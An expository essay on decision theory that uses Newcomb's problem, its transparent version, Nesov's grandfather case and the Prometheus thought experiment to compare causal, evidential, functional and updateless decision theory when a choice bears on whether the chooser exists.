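# Decisions that determine whether the decision-maker exists

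## What does it mean for a choice to determine whether the chooser exists?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what will follow from each option. Its standard examples assume that the agent exists. A small family of thought experiments drops that assumption. In these, an agent comes into being only if somebody expects beforehand that it will choose in a particular way. The shortest example comes from Vladimir Nesov, who writes on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this discussion has taken place. In it, a grandfather decides to have children only if his grandchildren will take one box in Newcomb's problem.

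In Newcomb's problem, a person can take either a closed box alone or both that box and another that visibly holds $1,000. Taking both seems to gain the person an extra $1,000.

Suppose the grandfather forecasts perfectly and a grandchild now reaches for both boxes. The grandfather would have foreseen this and had no children, so the grandchild would never have been born. The grandchild therefore seems able to make it true, just by reaching for both boxes, that they never existed.

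If the grandfather forecasts perfectly, the paradox is resolved because any grandchild who would take both boxes is never born. The case is less paradoxical, and the outcomes are easier to count, if the forecaster is slightly fallible. Suppose 200 such grandfathers could each have one grandchild, and half of these possible grandchildren would take one box while the other half would take both. If the grandfathers forecast correctly 99 times in 100, about 99 one-boxers and one two-boxer will be born. The two-boxer's existence is not a contradiction, because his grandfather forecast wrongly, and he goes on existing after he takes both boxes.

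The choice "determines" the grandchild's existence only in a peculiar sense. The grandfather predicts how a grandchild would choose and acts on that forecast, a grandchild is born or not, and any grandchild who is born later chooses. The forecast affects whether the grandchild exists through ordinary causes, and it matches the choice if the grandfather predicted correctly. Making the choice does not erase a grandchild who already exists.

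### Death, procreation and time travel

A person who steps off a cliff also makes a choice that bears on her existence, but she will still have existed. *You're in Newcomb's Box*, a LessWrong essay, distinguishes ceasing to exist from ceasing to have ever existed, and allows that a reader might dread one and not mind the other. Apart from how bad the outcomes are, the cases differ in what the act causes. Death is an effect of stepping off the cliff, so any decision theory will count it against the step. Taking both boxes does not cause the grandchild to stop existing, so if he has a reason to leave the $1,000 that concerns his existence, it has to come from something other than the effects of the act. Theories that agree about the cliff can therefore disagree about his case.

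Choices that determine whether *other* people exist are common, since every prospective parent makes one. The philosopher Bostrom describes much stranger ones, involving Adam and Eve, in *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*. In one case, Lazy Adam, the couple are the only people so far, and they know that if they have a child, billions of descendants will follow. Adam is tired of hunting, so he and Eve firmly intend to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. The chance of such a deer is ordinarily one in ten thousand.

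Bostrom is testing the principle that one should reason as if one were randomly drawn from all the observers who will ever have lived. On that principle, Adam is certain to be among the first two humans if only two ever live, but has about a one in a billion chance of it if two billion do. Weighing that improbability against the rarity of limping deer, Adam should put the odds at roughly 100,000 to 1 in favor of a deer turning up. It looks as if he can make a deer appear by planning to have children, but Bostrom denies this, because Adam's intention would indicate a deer without causing one, as a falling barometer indicates rain. Bostrom adds that if a real Adam had tried the scheme, almost certainly no deer would have come, and Adam's expectation would have been reasonable but mistaken.

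Adam's choice, like the grandchild's, is evidence about something he does not cause. But Adam exists whatever happens that morning, and only his descendants' existence is in question. Also, nothing in the forest tracks Adam's plans, whereas the grandfather tries to predict the grandchild's choice. His forecast gives the match between choosing and existing an ordinary explanation, and the match would hold across any number of families.

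Nesov's case involves no influence backward in time, unlike the better-known grandfather paradox of time travel. *Time Travel and the Limits of Logic* (2026) opens with a version of that paradox in which Tim leaves 2025 for 1921 to kill his grandfather, who is then an infant. If Tim succeeded, a later act would have caused an earlier death and removed the conditions for his own journey.

The two are easy to confuse, as the short forum post *Newcomb's Grandfather* illustrates. Omega, the customary name for the forecaster in these puzzles, offers you the boxes and says that if it predicted you would take both, it will go back in time and kill your grandfather. One reply points out that if time travel is impossible, "going back in time" can only mean that Omega predicted the choice and killed the grandfather because of that prediction. On this reading, the puzzle doesn't need a time machine.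 Omega makes a forecast, and your family line then continues or stops depending on it, which is Nesov's structure with a more hostile forecaster.

### Newcomb's problem and its transparent version

Robert Nozick introduced philosophers to Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who had formulated it. An agent can take either box B alone or both box A and box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A *predictor* (a being or process that acts on a forecast of what the agent will choose) put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. She has now gone away, and the agent knows all this.

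| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Within either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) makes the predictor right 99 percent of the time, and at that rate people who take one box average $990,000 while people who take both average $11,000. Nozick was interested in the conflict between two respectable rules. One is to take an option that does better whatever the state of the world, and the other is to maximize expected utility, the average value of an option's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. These probabilities are conditional on the choice, so they account for the evidence the choice gives about the prediction.

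In the transparent version, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. The predictor has filled box B only if she expected the agent to leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. The question is whether an agent who sees the million in box B should still leave the $1,000 in box A.

### Four theories and their verdicts

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. The choice does not affect what is in box B. If p is the chance that box B is full, taking only box B is worth p times $1,000,000 in expectation, and taking both boxes adds $1,000, whatever p is. Followers of CDT therefore take both boxes, and seeing the million only makes them more certain of that choice.

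*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news, judged by conditional probabilities. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, taking only box B is strong evidence that it is full, so followers of EDT take one box. When the boxes are transparent, they can already see what is inside, so their choice gives them no further evidence about it. If they see that box B is full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking only box B yields $1,000,000, so they take both.

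Yudkowsky and Soares proposed *functional decision theory* (FDT), the view that an agent should choose the output that would be best for her decision algorithm to give, wherever that algorithm is run or modelled. They compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but both will show 7,336 for 6,288 plus 1,048. They call this relation *subjunctive dependence*, which holds between two events when both would differ if the same algorithm gave a different output. So when a follower of FDT imagines taking both boxes, she imagines the forecast changing to match. She takes one box in the ordinary problem and also in the transparent one, where she can see the million.

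Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). It is the view that an agent should follow the policy that is best by its prior probabilities, without first discarding the possibilities that its observations exclude. According to the forum's reference page, *Updateless Decision Theory*, such an agent behaves as if it had made every commitment it would have liked to make beforehand. The agent takes one box in both versions.

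A *policy* here assigns an action to every observation one might receive. In the transparent problem, one sees that box B is either full or empty, and in each case one can leave box A or take both boxes, which gives four policies. One of these is to leave box A if box B is full and take both if it is empty. With a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time, this policy earns $1,000,000 in 99 cases out of 100 and $1,000 in the other, for an average of $990,010. The policy of taking both boxes whatever one sees earns $1,001,000 in one case out of 100 and $1,000 in the rest, for an average of $11,000. Anyone comparing these two policies before looking into the boxes will prefer the first, and a follower of UDT still uses that comparison after she has looked.

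Many philosophers think this is plainly a mistake. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz holds that the rational choice with transparent boxes is to take both, because doing so guarantees an extra $1,000, and he calls the opposite recommendation insane. Among people who see a million in the box, those who take both boxes leave richer. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people inclined to take both will almost always see an empty box. Both observations are correct. The two sides disagree about which comparison should guide someone who already knows what the boxes contain. Average payoffs cannot settle that disagreement, since Schwarz accepts them.

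Dai's theory models the agent as a program that takes an input (everything the agent remembers and perceives) and returns a decision. It models the universe as a larger program that calls the agent's program at various points. In this setup, a *decision algorithm* is the abstract procedure that maps what an agent observes to what it does, and it can run in several places or in none. An *instance* is one running of it, such as one person at one time and place.

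The distinction between a person and their decision algorithm explains how a grandfather's choice can depend on a decision made long after it. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* describes a decision algorithm as much smaller than a whole person, occurring more often and sometimes earlier than the person does. A grandfather who works out what his grandchild would do with the boxes only needs to consider the part of the grandchild that determines the choice, not their face or childhood, and he can do this decades before the grandchild exists. Nesov goes further and suggests that the agent *is* the algorithm, whose policy determines both what its instances do and which instances exist.

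### From a visible million to a visible chooser

Parfit's hitchhiker is another well-known case. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers a ride to the city if the agent will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the bargain, but she detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. Once safe in the city, the agent has nothing to gain by paying. Followers of CDT and EDT would not pay, and the driver can tell, so she leaves them behind. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that paying is exactly equivalent to taking one box in Newcomb's problem when both boxes are transparent, because in each case the agent gives up $1,000 after receiving a benefit that depended on a favorable prediction. In the hitchhiker's case, that benefit is survival rather than a million dollars.

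Nesov's case again changes what the agent can see, this time from a stack of money to the fact that she was born. In a companion image, he puts the chooser inside the box with the million, and if she takes both boxes, she has never existed. The argument for taking both boxes stays almost the same, except that "The million is there whatever I do" becomes "I exist whatever I do." *You're in Newcomb's Box* draws this parallel with a god, Prometheus, who creates only the people he expects to take one of two boxes.

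The parallel is imperfect, because an unfavorable forecast by the grandfather leaves no one to make a choice. With transparent boxes, an unfavorable forecast still leaves someone facing an empty box with a choice to make. The hitchhiker, too, could have found herself still in the desert. No one can observe that she was never born, so every chooser observes that she exists, and a policy for these cases specifies no action for the bad outcome.

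Timing also separates this case from Newcomb's problem, where an agent might be able to prepare before the prediction is made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that a causal decision theorist can grant that it is rational to *prepare* for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box, while maintaining that taking one box is itself irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise observe that followers of CDT and EDT, if warned in time, would bind themselves to take one box even when both are transparent. The forecast about the grandchild came before his birth, so he could not have trained himself, made a promise or signed anything in time for the grandfather to take it into account.

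## Does knowing that you exist settle the choice?

The grandchild who is about to take both boxes knows that he was born, and he may think this settles the matter. LessWrong readers argued about this idea in 2011, in the comments on HonoreDB's essay *You're in Newcomb's Box*. In the essay, Omega offers you two boxes that hold $100 each. You may take both or only box B, and Omega assures you that your choice will have no other consequences. Before you choose, Omega tells you that a god called Prometheus created you. Prometheus had blueprints for many possible human embryos, and for each one he guessed what the resulting person would do in this situation. If he guessed that the person would take only box B, he created the embryo and implanted it in a human woman. Otherwise, he left the blueprint unused. His guesses were very good but not perfect.

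Prometheus's guess had no effect on the money. Each box holds $100 for everyone who gets to open them, so leaving box A behind costs $100. Any benefit in return came before the person was born, when Prometheus chose their blueprint. One commenter wrote that Prometheus allocates life the way Newcomb's predictor allocates the million dollars.

### The argument for taking both boxes

A person who wants both boxes can reason as follows: I already exist. Prometheus made his guess long ago, and nothing I do now will undo my birth. Two boxes hold $200 and one holds $100, so I should take two. If I do, Prometheus guessed wrong about me, but his mistake does me no harm.

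Many commenters under *You're in Newcomb's Box* argued this way. One pointed out that Prometheus filtered embryos, which cannot think, so anyone able to consider the problem has already passed the filter. Another, Aris Katsaris, gave an example with higher stakes, in which Prometheus creates only people he expects to choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars, and is right 99.99 percent of the time. For every person like Katsaris, who would take the money, there would be about 10,000 who choose to mutilate themselves. Katsaris replied that those odds apply to Prometheus's creations in general, whereas he already knows which kind of person he is.

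For a follower of CDT, the important fact in this argument is that Prometheus acted in the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces one standard way of putting the point to a 1972 letter from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker to David Lewis. Stalnaker proposed weighting an act's possible outcomes by the probabilities of conditionals, such as "if I took both boxes, Prometheus would have created me." The act can't influence what Prometheus did, so this conditional has the same probability as the statement that Prometheus created me.

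Call that probability q. Let V be the dollar value the agent places on existing rather than never having lived, leaving aside the money in the boxes. If never having existed counts as zero, taking one box is worth q × (V + 100) and taking both is worth q × (V + 200), a difference of $100 × q in favor of taking both. Someone who knows that she exists sets q at 1 and expects to gain $100 by taking both. But a follower of CDT holds the past fixed, so she prefers both boxes at any q above zero, even if she isn't certain that she exists.

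Followers of EDT take both boxes here, although they take only one in the ordinary Newcomb problem, because they have already used the evidence of their own existence. In the formula that Yudkowsky and Soares give for EDT, an agent picks the act *a* with the highest E(U | *x*, *a*), where *x* is what she has observed. This is her expected utility, averaged over only the possibilities in which she observes *x* and does *a*. If *x* includes "I exist," then before comparing the acts she has already excluded every possibility in which Prometheus filed her blueprint away. Among the possibilities that remain, taking one box is worth V + 100 and taking both is worth V + 200.

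Her choice is still evidence, since if she takes both boxes, she learns that Prometheus misjudged her blueprint. But she has no stake in his record as a forecaster.

One commenter worked through a similar update with numbers. In the example, a predictor puts $1 million in box B if your parents took one box when they played, and there is a 95 percent chance that you will choose as they did. This resembles Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 95 percent of the time, except that you would never have been born if your parents had taken both boxes. You can therefore infer from your existence that they took one box and that the million is in box B. The commenter noted that most children in this model would still take one box, because most choose as their parents did, while the 5 percent who take both would get an extra $1,000.

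When the boxes are transparent, a follower of EDT can avoid seeing whether box B is full, so that taking only that box is still evidence that it is full. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that she would pay for a blindfold beforehand, because she expects to end up with less money if she sees inside. A commenter under HonoreDB's essay recommended carrying a blanket or a tea-cosy into the room and throwing it over the box.

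Nobody can set aside the fact that they exist, even by trying to ignore it, because only people who exist can take boxes. When an agent asks what is likely given that she takes both, she is already considering only possibilities in which Prometheus created her. To get a different answer, she has to ask what is likely given that her decision algorithm *would* take both boxes if anyone ran it. That could be true of the algorithm in a blueprint that Prometheus never used.

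### The same choice before creation

Suppose someone evaluates one-boxing and two-boxing before Prometheus looks through his blueprints. Let p be the chance that he guesses right about any given blueprint, and assume p is above one half. He then creates a future one-boxer with probability p and a future two-boxer with probability 1 − p. A blueprint he files away counts as a payoff of zero.

Being a one-boxer is worth p × (V + 100), and being a two-boxer is worth (1 − p) × (V + 200). Taking one box is better when the first of these is larger:

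p(V + 100) > (1 − p)(V + 200)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in V gives (2p − 1)V > 200 − 300p. Since p is above one half, 2p − 1 is positive, and dividing by it gives the condition:

V > (200 − 300p) / (2p − 1)

The table applies this to several levels of accuracy. The numbers are only illustrative, since HonoreDB gives Prometheus no percentage.

| Prometheus's accuracy (p) | One box, if V = 0 | Both boxes, if V = 0 | One box is better when V is above |
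|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | $51 | $98 | $2,350 |
| 0.6 | $60 | $80 | $100 |
| 2/3 | $66.67 | $66.67 | $0 |
| 0.9 | $90 | $20 | −$87.50 |
| 0.99 | $99 | $2 | −$98.98 |

If the agent places no value on existing apart from the money (V = 0), one-boxing is still better whenever p is above 2/3, because a one-boxer collects half as much as a two-boxer but is then more than twice as likely to be created. If she also values existing itself, one-boxing can be better even when Prometheus is less accurate. At p = 0.6, she should be a one-boxer if existing is worth more than $100 to her. If it is worth exactly $100, one-boxing and two-boxing both have an expected value of $120.

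Prometheus might also be better at spotting one kind of person than the other. If he created 90 percent of future one-boxers and 50 percent of future two-boxers, taking one box would be better for anyone whose V is above $25. The case for taking one box depends on how much more likely he is to create a one-boxer than a two-boxer, so if he created everybody, no one would have a reason to leave box A behind.

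These figures seem to favor taking one box very strongly when Prometheus is accurate, but a survey of the people he created would suggest the opposite. Suppose he has 1,000 blueprints for one-boxers and 1,000 for two-boxers, and he is right 99 percent of the time. He creates 990 one-boxers, who leave with $100 each, and 10 two-boxers, who leave with $200 each. The survey would show that people who took both boxes received twice as much. The $99 and $2 in the table come from dividing each group's total winnings, $99,000 and $2,000, by all 1,000 blueprints of that kind, including those Prometheus never used.

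In Newcomb's problem, people mainly defend taking one box on the grounds that one-boxers end up richer. One commenter noted that this reason is missing here, since nobody can observe that the other two-boxers never existed. Another concluded that the two-boxers are the winners because, though fewer, they all exist and have $200. The dispute is therefore partly about who counts in the average. One-boxers do far better on average if a blueprint in a file counts as someone who got nothing, but two-boxers do better if only people count.

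### Why not take the visible million as well?

The obvious reply to "I exist whatever I do" is that the same reasoning would lead a person to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem when the boxes are transparent. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses the transparent version to illustrate how an agent should use her observations to update her beliefs, and an agent can also observe that she exists. If she thinks seeing the million is no reason to take the extra $1,000, she needs to explain why knowing that she exists is a reason to take the extra $100.

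This reply will only persuade people who would leave the $1,000 behind. Several commenters would not, and one wrote that only an idiot would take a single box after seeing that both were full. But one participant who had defended taking both transparent boxes later conceded that taking one was correct, after reading a paper by Yudkowsky on an earlier decision theory of his. They weren't sure they could do it if the situation were real.

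There may also be a way to treat the two cases differently. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes teaching the problem to undergraduates. Few of the students who took one box followed EDT, and many of them agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both are transparent. They argued that *committing* to one box makes the predictor likely to put the million in. Schwarz thinks this is most convincing if you know in advance that you will face the problem. But the people Prometheus creates, like the grandchild, had no chance to commit before the forecast, so the students could consistently leave $1,000 in a transparent box and still take both boxes from Omega.

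A commenter under HonoreDB's essay made the same distinction using Parfit's hitchhiker. If you are dying in the desert, you have good reason to become someone who will pay, and you later pay because you have become that person. If instead you appear out of nowhere in the city, Omega might tell you that a driver brought you there because she expected you to pay. You never agreed to anything, and refusing to pay can't undo the ride. It would only show that someone was mistaken. Everyone in the Prometheus case is in the same position as this second hitchhiker.

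Whether this difference matters depends on why we thought the first hitchhiker should pay. If the reason was his commitment, it doesn't apply to the second hitchhiker or to Prometheus's creations. Yudkowsky and Soares instead think an agent should act as she would have committed herself to act, whether or not she ever had the chance, because the driver's prediction depends on what her decision algorithm returns. On that view, the second hitchhiker should pay too, provided the driver really worked out what he would do. I exist because of a prediction about my choice, just as he is in the city because of one, and my not remembering a bargain doesn't change the prediction.

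### Evidence that can only point one way

Another commenter argued that updating on your own existence is dangerous because you can never update on *not* existing. Ordinary evidence can go either way. Someone who thinks box B is 50 percent likely to be full will look inside and become certain that it is either full or empty, and the two results average out to her original 50 percent. Now suppose there is a 50 percent chance that Prometheus will use a particular blueprint. If he uses it, the person he creates eventually goes from 50 percent to certainty, but if he doesn't, nobody exists to go from 50 percent to zero. Every agent who updates on existing therefore moves in the same direction, and no agent accounts for the cases in which being a two-boxer prevented someone from being created.

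A second reader answered that people in this case are updating on what Omega told them, not on their existence, and that he could have told them something else, such as that Prometheus selected two-boxers. The first commenter proposed a test, which is to imagine deciding to take both boxes and notice whether you think "then Prometheus must have been wrong" or "then Prometheus probably didn't create me." If you think he must have been wrong, you updated on your existence at some point. Omega's testimony doesn't avoid the problem either, because he could never have told anyone that Prometheus had left their blueprint in the file.

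The commenter is right that these updates don't average out across all the blueprints, but it doesn't follow that anyone who updates ends up with a false belief. All 1,000 people in the survey correctly believe that Prometheus created them. The ten who take both boxes also correctly believe that this earns them an extra $100. The commenter's observation supports taking one box only if we add that an agent should choose in the way that does best across all the blueprints, including those that were never used. UDT builds this requirement into its procedure.

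People who take both boxes reject the requirement. When Prometheus misjudges a two-boxer's blueprint, he creates a person who would otherwise never have lived, and she gains $100 by taking the second box. His mistake harms no one who exists. When he judges such a blueprint correctly, no one exists to miss the money. One commenter called a bet whose penalty falls on the nonexistent "a sucker's bait," arguing that you can reward or punish only people who exist.

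This is a better reason to separate the two cases than the certainty that one exists. A two-boxer who faces an empty transparent box can regret her policy, but one who exists only as a blueprint in Prometheus's file can't regret anything. So a person could accept the case for taking one transparent box, because a two-boxer would lose a million dollars, and still think that no one loses anything when Prometheus leaves a blueprint unused. She would have to reject the zero in the calculation, which treats never existing as an outcome that can be ranked below having $100. Whether never existing can be ranked this way depends on what V measures.

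The argument resurfaced years later in a dispute about FDT between two bloggers, omnizoid and Heighn. In their example, a creator makes only people he predicts will cut off their own legs. Life without legs is worse than life with them but better than never existing. Heighn argued that a follower of FDT would cut off her legs, because her decision procedure also runs in the creator's head when he is considering whether to make her. omnizoid replied in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* that "you only make decisions after you exist," and that by then there is no chance of not existing, whatever you do.

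Neither of them doubts that people disposed to cut off their legs are more likely to exist. For omnizoid, this shows only that it can be beneficial to be someone who acts irrationally, just as it would be if a demon tortured everyone who was rational. Yudkowsky and Soares resist separating rational action from the disposition it is beneficial to have. They point out that followers of every theory can agree that it would be great news that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and they find it strange that the correct theory of rationality would be one you'd want to hide from her. A parent who could choose which blueprint to give Prometheus would certainly want a one-boxer's.

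One commenter on the exchange suggested replacing the word "rational" with "useful." We can then ask which act is most useful in a given situation and, separately, which decision algorithm is most useful to have. In the Prometheus case, the most useful act is to take both boxes, but the most useful algorithm is one that takes one box. This rewording makes it easier to see that the parties agree about most of the facts, but someone sitting in front of the boxes still wouldn't know which of the two questions to act on. Another commenter thought the real issue was whether you can be wrong about existing, since you might be a simulation that the creator is running to make his forecast. If so, the premise "I exist whatever I do" would be in doubt.

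### A creator who is never wrong

So far Prometheus has been fallible, so a person who takes both boxes can regard herself as one of his mistakes. This is impossible if he never makes mistakes. Someone who exists and knows that Prometheus is perfect can infer that she will take one box. The possibility "I exist and take both" has probability zero.

This causes trouble for EDT because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the probability of S given A as the probability of both divided by the probability of A, provided that the probability of A is not zero. If "I exist and take both" has a probability of zero, a follower of EDT who tries to evaluate taking both boxes has to divide by zero. Taking both is worth V + 200 to her if Prometheus is right 99 percent of the time, or even if he makes only one mistake in a billion, but its value is undefined if he makes none.

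Yudkowsky and Soares handle this by having the agent ignore any act with a probability of zero. A follower of EDT then takes one box because it is the only option left. The calculation before creation also favors one box, but she reaches that choice without comparing the two options. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with the general point that, given extreme enough starting beliefs, such an agent could do anything. If she knew that Prometheus infallibly selected people who would set fire to both boxes, the same rule would have her burn them.

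Followers of CDT don't need the probability of the act, so they can still compare the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which perfect prediction makes taking one box plainly rational in Newcomb's problem, because the agent is then choosing only between a million dollars and a thousand. In the Prometheus case, the parallel claim would be that the agent is choosing between living with $100 and never having lived. The philosopher Howard Sobel argued that certainty about the prediction changes nothing, since a person who takes one box would still have done better by taking both. To apply this argument to Prometheus, we hold the past fixed and imagine that he created her and that she takes $200, even though he would then have made a mistake he never makes.

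A follower of CDT can run into a different difficulty. If she is certain that she exists and that Prometheus is infallible, she must expect to take one box, but if she is also certain that she will follow CDT, she must expect to take both. To be consistent, she has to doubt either that Prometheus is infallible or that she will follow CDT. One commenter under HonoreDB's essay preferred to doubt the creator, and would take both boxes and prove Omega wrong even if an omniscient Omega had made only people who would take one. If that contradicted the problem, the commenter argued, the problem had been paradoxical from the beginning.

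The calculation before creation avoids both difficulties. When p is 1, being a one-boxer is worth V + 100 and being a two-boxer is worth zero, because Prometheus never creates anyone who would take both boxes. Both values are well defined because they depend on what a blueprint's algorithm would do, whether or not anyone exists to do it. But a person already facing the boxes can use those values only if she gives weight to possibilities that her own existence rules out.

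## How does an algorithm choose when some of its instances may not exist?

If we accept Nesov's proposal about who is choosing, it seems less strange to give weight to possibilities in which one was never born. He made the proposal in a comment on philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay about whether people can control the past.

Carlsmith imagines two perfect copies of a deterministic computer program, far apart, in rooms that look exactly alike, each with a whiteboard. A deterministic program always does the same thing in the same circumstances, so whatever one copy writes, the other writes too. Carlsmith argues that each copy therefore controls what appears on the other's whiteboard, even though it can never touch it. We could also say that one algorithm controls both copies. Which description we use makes little difference as long as both copies are certain to exist.

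The distinction between an algorithm and its instances matters more when the agent's policy determines which instances exist. If a policy leaves one room empty, there is no copy in that room to control the copy in the other. If it leaves both rooms empty, no copy controls anything, but what the algorithm would have written still explains why nobody is there. Nesov therefore thinks of the agent as the algorithm, which the instances only carry out, rather than as one instance that controls the others.

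In everyday life too, a policy affects which instances of an agent exist. Someone whose policy is never to gamble will never stand in a casino wondering whether to double her bet, so that instance of her does not exist, even though she does. Nesov's cases are unusual because a policy can leave the agent with no instances at all.

In one of these cases, the chooser is inside the box with the million. Nesov gives it only one sentence, so to fill in the details we will suppose that the predictor puts both the money and the chooser into box B if she expects the chooser to leave box A behind, and otherwise puts in neither. If the agent is the person in the box, a policy of taking both boxes usually leaves no agent for the policy to be good or bad for. If the agent is the algorithm, we can compare what happens under each of the two answers it could return.

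### The procedure step by step

The comparison goes as follows.

1. List every policy the algorithm could follow.
2. For each policy, go through the possible worlds and work out which instances each world would contain and what they would do. Some worlds may contain none.
3. Put a value on each world as a whole, including any world without instances.
4. Multiply each value by the world's prior probability, which is the probability the agent gives it before using any observations as evidence, and add up the results.
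5. Choose the policy with the highest total, and do whatever it assigns to the observation at hand.

In symbols, the agent looks for the policy π that maximizes

Σ_w P(w) × U(w, π)

where P(w) is the prior probability of world w, and U(w, π) is the value of that world if the algorithm follows π. A world in this formula is not a finished history. It is a setup with a blank where the algorithm's policy should go, and we get a history by filling in the blank. The policy therefore never alters P(w). Any effect it has on who exists shows up in U(w, π).

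The chooser in the box has one possible observation (being in the box with the million) and two possible policies. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, we can use two worlds, one in which she judges this algorithm correctly and one in which she misjudges it. The table leaves out any value of existing apart from the money.

| Policy | Predictor is right (0.99) | Predictor is wrong (0.01) | Weighted total |
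|---|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | Chooser exists and gets $1,000,000 | Nobody exists, $0 | $990,000 |
| Take both boxes | Nobody exists, $0 | Chooser exists and gets $1,001,000 | $10,010 |

The total for taking both boxes is $990 lower than in the ordinary transparent problem, because a correct forecast now leaves nobody to collect the $1,000 from box A.

The chooser can be completely certain at every step that she exists. She treats being in the box as the observation her policy responds to, but she doesn't use it to remove two of the four cells from the table.

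### Worlds as programs

The procedure comes from UDT, which treats possible worlds as programs that may call the agent's program, S. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai gives the agent preferences about execution histories, complete records of what the world programs do. The agent works out how each world program would run for each output S could return, then chooses the output whose histories it prefers.

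McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, states this more formally. Let *f* be a mapping from inputs to outputs, which is another name for a policy, and let *E* be a list with one execution history for each world program. A function M(*f*, *E*) gives the probability that the programs would run in exactly that way if the algorithm implemented *f*. The expected utility of *f* is then

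EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E)

This is more general than the formula with P(w). The agent can be unsure how a program would run even when she knows the policy, because the calculation may be too long to finish. She can also care about combinations of worlds, such as wanting at least one of two to go well. If she can work out every history and her preferences about each world don't depend on what happens in the others, this reduces to the simpler sum.

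Dai introduces the weights P(w) to help represent the agent's *preferences* about programs. On that reading, if a grandchild gives weight to a world in which his grandfather stayed childless, the weight measures how much that world counts when he ranks policies. It doesn't imply that he doubts his own birth. This helps answer the complaint that an updateless agent believes something she can see is false, but it also gives critics a specific objection, because they can say that they care only about the world they are in.

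An updateless agent still learns from evidence in ordinary cases. Dai describes an urn with five red and five white balls, from which someone draws balls one at a time. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the next ball is red, and she scores higher the more accurate she is. The best policy is to state the proportion of red balls left in the urn, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 if the first ball drawn is red. An agent who updated on each draw would give the same answers.

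Dai's agent gets these answers without discarding any world. Dai notes that the agent can safely ignore a program if it never calls S with the input she has received *and* what happens in it is logically independent of her output. Such a program adds the same amount to every policy's total, so it can't change which policy is best. Suppose the grandfather died in an accident at age ten. That world contains no grandchildren, whatever they would have done with the boxes, so the grandchild can ignore it. Now suppose he lived, worked out that his grandchildren would take both boxes, and decided against having children. That world also never calls S with the input "I have been born," but what happens in it depends on what S would return, so the grandchild has to keep it.

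Someone who updates on existence drops both worlds, because neither contains her. She applies only the first half of Dai's test.

Counterfactual mugging shows how much the second half can matter. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, Nesov introduced this case in March 2009, five months before Dai's essay. In Dai's version, the agent starts with $100 and Omega tosses a coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for the $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. Paying leaves her with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. Refusing leaves her with $100 either way. S never makes a choice in the tails half of Dai's program, because the program consults only Omega's prediction there, but the $10,000 in that half is the only reason to pay.

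### A program that never calls the agent

A world without instances is a program that finishes without calling S, which causes no technical difficulty. A program that prints a receipt for each customer still finishes normally on a day with no customers, and there is still a record of what it did. In the same way, a world program can contain a line that calls S and end without reaching it. It still has an execution history, which the agent can rank against others.

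The answer S would have given is also well defined, just as the rules of addition determine the sum of two numbers that no one has ever added. A harder question, about counterpossibles, is whether "what the agent would do on being born" still makes sense when the answer prevents the birth.

In a related model, the world program does not strictly need to call the agent program, because the world could contain a different program that does the same job. Dai likewise allows that if a program S′ always gives the same output as S, the agent's choice also determines what S′ returns. For example, a grandfather working with pencil and paper may follow steps very different from his grandchild's thinking and still reach the same answer.

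Dai leaves open how to find the instances. He can say which lines of a program call S, but the physical universe has no labeled lines, and he lists translating preferences about the universe into preferences about programs as a major unsolved problem. Kosoy and Appel later developed a theory aimed at this gap in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. Their agents consider hypotheses about physical states and computations together, and an operation called the bridge transform determines, roughly, which computations a physical universe runs. With such a theory, the second step of the procedure could be carried out from a physical description alone, whereas thought experiments simply stipulate where the instances are.

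### Choosing the policy before looking

The procedure first picks a complete policy, then takes the action that policy specifies. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) defend this order in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* with a blackmail example. An artificial agent has become rich on the stock market. A researcher who can predict it perfectly has built a virus that will cost him and the agent at least $150 million each unless the agent sends him $100 million within a day. The researcher is very cautious and will release the virus only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay.

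An agent that compares its options only after the virus is released will pay, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the agent's policy is to refuse, he doesn't release it, and the agent loses nothing.

Soares and Fallenstein also offer a general argument. An agent that chooses among policies can always imitate one that responds to its observations case by case, because "do what looks best given what I have observed" is itself a policy. The reverse isn't true. Choosing among all the policies therefore can't give a lower expected value, as measured by the prior. This is correct, but it doesn't help an agent that does face the virus, perhaps because a fallible researcher misjudged it. Refusing costs that agent an extra $50 million, which raises again the dispute about whether to take both transparent boxes.

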